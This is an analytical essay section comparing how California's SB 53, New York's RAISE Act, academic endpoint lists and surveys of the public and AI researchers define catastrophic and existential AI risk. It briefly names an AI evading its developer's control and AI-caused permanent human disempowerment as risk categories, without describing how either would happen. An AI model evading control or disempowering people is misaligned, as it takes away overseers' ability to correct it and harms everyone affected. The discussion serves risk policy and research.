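California and New York use numerical thresholds in laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives California's definition of a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

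The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

California excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

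New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with wording almost identical to California's. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The two laws now share one definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as its effective date.

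California's figure also started higher. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft that required harm to more than 100 people. One advantage of a numerical definition is that lawmakers could halve the number without discussing humanity's potential. But they arrived at 50 through political bargaining, and no fact about disasters makes it the right number.

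Neither state set out to define existential catastrophe. A low threshold suits laws about early warning, since a regulator who waited for a worldwide disaster would act too late. But "catastrophic" now has very different meanings. A loss of 10% of humanity would be 16 million times the states' threshold of 50 people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of several million deaths, and even that is tens of thousands of times the states' figure.

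### Lives against money

Summaries of the state laws, including the California committee's own synopsis, often mention 50 deaths, but the definition counts serious injuries equally. An incident that seriously injures 51 people meets the threshold even if nobody dies. An incident that kills 50 people and injures nobody does not meet it unless it also causes enough damage.

The two thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, also imply that each death or serious injury is equivalent to $20 million. In the Californian draft with a threshold of 100 people, the figure was $10 million. Lawmakers may not have intended this comparison, but anyone who puts both a number of victims and a sum of money in a definition has to choose their relative size.

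Because an incident has to meet one threshold or the other, smaller harms of different kinds are not added together. An incident that kills 45 people and causes $900 million in damage meets neither threshold, although most people would probably think it worse than one that causes $1.1 billion in damage and no deaths, which meets the damage threshold.

Measuring damage in dollars also gives more weight to expensive property. A flood that destroys 100,000 homes worth $5,000 each causes $500 million in damage, which is below the threshold. A fire that destroys 600 homes worth $2 million each causes $1.2 billion in damage and qualifies, even though it leaves far fewer people homeless. Both states also exclude falls in the value of company shares, so a stock-market crash that ruined millions of pensioners would not count as property damage.

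Inflation will lower the real value of the monetary threshold. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in 20 years will buy about as much as $550 million buys now. California requires an annual review of how the law defines the models and developers it covers, but not of the harm thresholds.

Requiring harm to come from a single incident excludes harms that accumulate. If a hundred separate AI incidents each killed 30 people, 3,000 people would die, but no incident would reach the threshold. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that an existential catastrophe could develop in a similar way, with many smaller disruptions weakening economies, political institutions and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.

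Kasirzadeh contrasts this with Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is one decisive event rather than a combination of events that is "bad in sum". The problem therefore also affects some definitions based on value. Kasirzadeh's own definition, an unrecoverable decline in humanity's "potential to thrive", covers gradual losses but is again open to the dispute about potential.

### Lists of endpoints

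Death and damage thresholds cannot capture a loss of freedom, however severe. A list of outcomes can. Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 preprint on AI risk, treat existential catastrophe as a "family of endpoints" with three members:

- *Human extinction*: no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive.
- *Irreversible civilisational collapse*: people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
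- *Permanent human disempowerment*: humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic way of regaining it.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that mortality alone cannot measure how severe an existential catastrophe is, and they do not put these outcomes on one scale of damage. A large, healthy and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered, while the survivors of a war with an extraordinary death toll might still be able to rebuild.

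Separate endpoints also make estimates easier to interpret, as long as nobody simply adds or multiplies them. The endpoints can overlap, since extinction also ends humanity's influence. Suppose the chance is 2% for extinction, 3% for irreversible collapse, and 5% for permanent disempowerment. The chance of at least one endpoint is then 5% if the first two always involve disempowerment, and 10% if no two of them ever occur together.

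Sienicki and Sienicki's list still relies on "potential". A permanent collapse counts as existential when it destroys or drastically curtails humanity's long-term potential, and disempowerment counts when it is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential. Even extinction qualifies only on the assumption that it would end the relevant prospects for humanity's future. Their overall definition of existential AI risk is close to Bostrom's and Ord's wording and refers to outcomes that "permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future potential".

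Sienicki and Sienicki could delete the word and keep the three endpoints. People could then accept the list for different reasons, as they might accept a list of crimes. But "viable" civilisation and "meaningful" influence would still need interpretation. Sienicki and Sienicki say that recovery need not restore today's institutions or technologies, so someone has to decide whether a world of peaceful farming villages is viable. They also represent human influence by a number from 0 to 1, but they don't give a way to measure it or a cut-off.

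The choice of endpoints is a value judgment too. If humanity kept full control of its future and built farms on other planets where trillions of animals lived in misery, none of the three endpoints would have occurred. Someone who gives great weight to animal suffering would want a fourth endpoint to cover this case.

### The five scenarios

The table applies the 10% threshold, the two federal definitions and the three endpoints to the test scenarios. It counts only deaths that the event itself causes.

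| Scenario | Loss of 10% of humanity | Federal "existential risk" | Federal "global catastrophic risk" | List of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting low-technology society | Only when the Earth becomes uninhabitable | Only when the Earth becomes uninhabitable | Depends on what counts as a setback | Only when the Earth becomes uninhabitable |
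| Dictatorship with a small chance of escape | No, if it kills few people | No | Probably | Depends on whose influence counts and what is "realistic" |
| Non-human successors | No | Yes | Depends on whether they continue human civilisation | Yes, unless they count as continuing humanity |
| Great loss followed by recovery | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The state laws apply to these scenarios only if they involve one of the listed kinds of AI incident. An AI-designed plague that wiped out humanity would exceed the laws' thresholds, but so would an attack that killed 51 people.

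Unlike Bostrom's definition, the definitions in this section don't require calling the low-technology society (scenario 2) a disaster while its people are living well. But the society does end in extinction. Neither the federal definition nor the list of endpoints includes the word "premature", so that extinction would count however late it came. In practice, a time limit avoids this difficulty, since the federal estimates cover only 30 years and Sienicki and Sienicki want every estimate to specify its period.

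The dictatorship (scenario 3) is the most serious omission from a death count, because a regime could take over the world with almost no bloodshed. The state laws could miss it even if the rulers relied on AI, because an incident counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys enough property. The laws would also exclude the risk of a takeover that began through lawful federal government activity, whatever harm it caused.

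It is unclear whether this case meets any of the listed endpoints, although the list seems designed for such cases. If the rulers are human, some people still have great influence over the future, and Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their measure does not settle how influence should be distributed among people. They also distinguish an outcome from its probability, so a 99% chance that the regime will last does not mean that permanent disempowerment has already happened. A reader could answer that a 1% chance of escape is not "realistic", so the takeover counts immediately. Greaves's formula avoids this difficulty because it measures the loss of expected value at the time of the takeover.

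Under the federal definitions, the peaceful arrival of non-human successors (scenario 4) could be an existential risk without being a global catastrophic one. It meets the definition of existential risk because *Homo sapiens* dies out. A global catastrophic risk must involve harm or a setback to civilisation, and it is hard to say that either has occurred if the successors carry on human science, art and institutions.

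The war (scenario 5) kills five times as many people as the 10% threshold requires. The threshold can reasonably include the war and the list of endpoints can reasonably exclude it, because the two definitions have different purposes. An official planning food supplies and hospitals needs to prepare for four billion deaths whether or not civilisation will recover three centuries later. A researcher studying permanent losses needs to distinguish this war from one that ends civilisation for good.

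### Agreement and lost cases

A numerical threshold is most precise after the event, when officials can count victims and estimate damage, although nobody would survive an extinction to do this. Before the event, officials have to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and experts can disagree widely about that.

A definition based on a death count is easier to agree on, but it excludes permanent losses that kill few people. That is acceptable in a law about reporting accidents, but not in a general definition of existential catastrophe, since lasting global tyranny is one of the main reasons for looking beyond extinction. A list of outcomes can include tyranny by naming it explicitly, for example as "permanent rule by a small group over everyone else". Some people would object to that wording, but they could at least see which judgment they were being asked to accept.

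Governments and researchers could report expected deaths alongside a separate probability for each outcome on a list, rather than choose a single measure. A bloodless dictatorship would then have a low death toll and a high probability of permanent disempowerment, and readers could weigh the two figures according to their own values.

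## How wording changes survey answers

Researchers also turn definitions of existential catastrophe into survey questions, and they have to choose how to word them. Psychologists ask the public how bad extinction would be, and other researchers ask experts how likely it is. The results show how people respond to a description but cannot show which definition is right, just as a poll of philosophers cannot show whether totalism is true.

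### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would rank these outcomes in that order, from best to worst, but they may disagree about which of the two differences is greater. Parfit expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second ends humanity's future.

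Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this comparison to the British and American public and to students. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and didn't specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the smaller death toll to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

The change to 80% probably affected the answers. With a population of eight billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion, a ratio of four to one. In Parfit's version the ratio is 99 to one. Someone who goes only by deaths will choose the first step in both versions, but someone who also gives some weight to the future is more likely to choose the second step in the 80% version, because the difference in deaths is smaller. With Parfit's numbers, even fewer people might have chosen the second step.

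In the main study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five groups, each with its own wording. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues count participants who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They repeated the study with 855 Americans.

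| Version of the question | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who did |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| The same, but the victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| The basic version, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The basic version, with a very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

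The versions about zebras and sterilisation were meant to draw attention away from the suffering of the people who die. Both raised the share of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of sterilisation in the American sample was not statistically significant. This suggests that many people who read about a catastrophe think mainly about its victims. By that standard, killing 80% of humanity already does most of the harm that extinction would.

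Participants were reminded that humanity could have a long future if it survives, even after a catastrophe, and has none if it goes extinct. They could have worked out almost all of this themselves, yet the share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both countries. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to give this answer. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the answers to the basic version may not be people's considered views. That is plausible, but a reminder about the victims might have moved the answers the other way, and the experiment doesn't show that either reminder is fairer.

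### A very good future

In the last version, humanity survives far into the future, and life improves in every conceivable way. War, crime and depression have disappeared, and people are much happier than they are now. If the catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, the survivors' descendants recover and then reach this future. This description raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from about a fifth to two-thirds or more. Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only the basic version and this one, the share rose from 37% to 77%.

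This result matters for definitions based on lost potential, because they measure a catastrophe by what humanity would otherwise have had. A definition that mentions only "potential" leaves readers to imagine that future. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. The better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (the correlation was 0.51). Two people with the same moral views who imagine very different futures could therefore disagree widely about how large a loss "the destruction of humanity's potential" would be.

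People who work to prevent existential catastrophe seem to find extinction uniquely bad even without being told that the future would be very good. The researchers recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, mainly through effective altruism and existential-risk groups. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 95% in the version with a very good future. This fits Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field is unrepresentative, though the sample was small and only 14% female. The results do not show whether these people differ from the public in their values or in how good they expect the future to be.

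Few people would object to the future described in the experiment, because it includes no space settlement, digital minds or enhanced bodies. An anarcho-primitivist could picture it as a world of contented foragers. The 77% result therefore supports only the weaker claim that most people think losing a long, happy future would be a great loss, and doesn't support technological maturity as a standard.

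This version was also the only one in which the description of extinction added that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Some participants may have responded to that addition more than to the missing happiness.

The percentages leave out everyone who gave an unexpected ranking. At Oxford, this was a third of the students who saw the basic version but only 15% of those who read about the very good future. With these students included, 24% of the first group and 65% of the second found extinction uniquely bad, so the effect remains large.

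No version included a bad future that people survive, so the experiment doesn't show whether the public would put a permanent dictatorship, or the lasting low-technology society of scenario 2, in the same category as extinction. A researcher could test this by replacing the 80% catastrophe with one of those futures and asking the same question.

### Extinction by itself and beside other problems

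The wording of a question may also affect how many people call extinction bad. In 2019, Schubert and colleagues offered Americans a choice between "bad" and "not bad", and 78% called extinction bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, did not repeat Parfit's comparison, but they asked about extinction in the next 100 years and added "good" and "neither good nor bad" as separate answers. In their two American samples, 69% and 66% called extinction bad, and about a quarter chose the middle answer. The extra option may explain the difference, but so may the time limit or the different participants.

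The format had a much larger effect on questions about priorities. In one of the American samples, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Respondents in the other sample ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Agreement with a sentence about extinction, such as the Center for AI Safety's statement, is therefore weak evidence of what people would give up to prevent it.

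Most of the participants whom Coleman and colleagues asked about their assumptions had imagined extinction as a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and involved great suffering. Answers to a general question about extinction are therefore a poor guide to views on painless extinction (scenario 1), although participants on average still considered extinction bad when it involved no suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for considering extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die, all of which a person can accept without being a totalist.

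### Whether more happy people make the world better

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested how widely Americans share the totalist assumption that an extra happy person makes the world better. In one study, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. They rated whether adding one more person would make that world better or worse, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good.

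Participants rated adding an extremely happy person 5.1 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.1, about equally far from the midpoint. In a second study with 369 participants, adding a happy person scored 5.6 if the world had been empty and 4.7 if it already held ten billion people. On average, participants did not share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people.

Answers may depend on how the new person is described. When Schubert and colleagues asked simply whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5, close to the midpoint. Caviola and colleagues also report a study by the economist Dean Spears in which 46% of participants preferred a larger population to a smaller one if everyone had an "excellent" life, and 35% did if the lives were merely "good". A totalist would prefer the larger population in both cases.

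In the online discussion *the psychology of population ethics*, one reader objects that people find it very hard to think only about the person who comes into existence. They may call an extra happy life good because they imagine delighted parents. The imaginary worlds remove some of this problem, since an empty world has no parents, and participants rated the happy newcomer highest there. But participants may still have brought in ideas from ordinary life, such as a wish for the newcomer to have company.

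Support for larger populations also weakens as the numbers grow. In another study, 789 participants compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. The researchers told them that neither civilisation would be overcrowded or short of resources, and excluded those who did not accept this. Half the participants compared happy civilisations and half compared unhappy ones. Scores above 4 on the response scale favour the larger civilisation.

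| Sizes compared | Happy civilisations | Unhappy civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 people | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.7 | 2.3 |

For a totalist, ten billion happy people are ten times as good as one billion, but participants slightly preferred the smaller number. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people. Some participants still mentioned crowding in their comments, so they may not have fully accepted the set-up.

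Bostrom's calculation works only if each extra life adds as much value as the last. Participants agreed that a happy life adds value, but they did not give every further life the same value. A person with these views can believe without contradiction that extinction would be terrible and that the low-technology society loses nothing important by staying small.

Many participants also gave more weight to suffering than a totalist would. Caviola and colleagues told one group to assume that the happiness and unhappiness in an imaginary population were equally intense. On average, this group said that about 62% of the population had to be happy for its existence to be better than its nonexistence. A totalist would think it better for a population with 55% happy people to exist, but 55% is below the group's average threshold. However, 37% of all participants in the study, including those who judged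 the balance within a single life, set the threshold at 50% or 51%, as a totalist would.

Participants thought it better to add unhappy people to an even unhappier world if this raised average happiness, even though it made the total worse. Their preference for the better total became stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect. The experiments are good evidence that the public does not follow any single theory of population ethics, and that answers change with the example. To accept a definition that depends on totalism, many people would have to accept a conclusion they resist, though their resistance does not refute that conclusion.

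### "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

Researchers who survey experts usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, but their description of the catastrophe can include a value judgment. The best-known example comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. The main outcome was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three questions about this outcome, all beginning "What probability do you put on". The table gives the 2023 results from the paper's 2024 preprint.

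| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In 2022, 149 people answered the first question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. Another 162 answered the second, with a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%.

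The second question should not get a higher answer than the first, because losing control of AI systems is only one way in which AI advances could cause the outcome. Yet its median answer was twice as high in both years. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. But people were assigned to the versions at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a specific danger makes it easier to imagine.

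AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Respondents gave the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median of 5% and a mean of only 9%. If permanent and severe disempowerment is always extremely bad, this category includes every outcome in the other questions, so one would expect its mean to be at least as high as theirs.

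Having to divide 100% among the outcomes may have lowered the answers. Some researchers may also think a permanently disempowered humanity could be fairly well off, for instance under wise and generous machines. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people had in mind were extinction or similar disempowerment. The similar medians are consistent with that suggestion but cannot prove it.

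### What the combined outcome hides

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader explains that the wording goes beyond extinction to include events that would effectively end humanity without killing everyone. As a result, nobody can tell how much of an answer refers to extinction. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment without it, while another thinks the reverse. Both would answer 10%, but if asked only about extinction, they would answer 9% and 1%.

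AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a small share of the result, since some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments. It warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, much as the press has misread Ord's 1 in 6 estimate.

The word "similarly" also requires a value judgment, because respondents have to decide which forms of disempowerment are as severe as extinction. Someone who values human control for its own sake may include a comfortable life under machine rule, while someone who cares mainly about happiness may leave it out. Two people with the same forecast can therefore give different probabilities.

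It is unclear whether the question covers the dictatorship in scenario 3 if the rulers are human, and the same is true of Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoint of permanent disempowerment. Of the 1,345 AI researchers who rated a list of dangers, 73% thought that a similar danger, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that such ratings do not separate how likely a danger is from how bad it would be.

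Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts has good answers to a different criticism, that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. These checks make it unlikely that a few committed activists produced the result, but they do not show how respondents would have answered a question about extinction alone.

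### Forecasts of extinction alone

Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, in a question that did not include disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report median estimates of 0.38% for 88 superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, and 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk.

The gap between 0.38% and the 5% in the survey of AI researchers evidently reflects who answered as well as the narrower outcome. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts forecast the same event, yet their medians differ by a factor of eight. The 2100 deadline may also have lowered the tournament's estimates.

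Organisers could make the outcome more exact by using a population count, such as defining extinction as fewer than 10,000 people alive in 2100. Forecasters would not then need to judge how severe an outcome is, and could disagree about the future while still answering the same question. But this threshold, like any death count, would exclude a world in which eight billion people live under machines they can never overrule, an outcome that could count in the AI Impacts survey. The result would therefore not be an estimate of all existential risk.

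The format in which people give a number can affect their answer far more than the outcome they are forecasting. The 2024 preprint describes an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower estimates when they saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

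AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of their colleagues. It also doubts that someone who means one in a million would write 5% when 0% was available. That is a reasonable defence for the survey's respondents, who know more mathematics than most people. Among the general public, an answer such as 5% may partly reflect a habit of using whole percentages.

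### Recent surveys and other countries

Much of this evidence is now old. The 2023 respondents answered before three years of rapid progress in AI, so their estimates reflect what they thought then. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but it still described the new results as "coming soon" in its FAQ, which it wrote after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025.

Audience members at a public event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question. The adapted version added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank for a number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wording, because the audience had chosen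 to attend and AI had advanced considerably since 2023.

A newer survey of AI researchers raises a similar difficulty. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of respondents told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two figures do not measure by how much, because a person can be most optimistic about slower progress and still oppose a policy to bring it about.

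There is little evidence from outside Europe and North America. The experiments on Parfit's comparison used British and American samples, and those on population ethics used American ones. Coleman and colleagues surveyed 143 people in China, after excluding 59 others who failed an attention check. Of the 143, 70% called extinction bad, almost the same share as in the United States. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 15%, compared with 5% among Americans, but the difference was not statistically significant. This small online sample cannot represent China or the rest of the world.

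In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment than the others, and were somewhat less likely to respond. The survey cannot show whether they expected more danger or counted more outcomes as "similarly permanent and severe".
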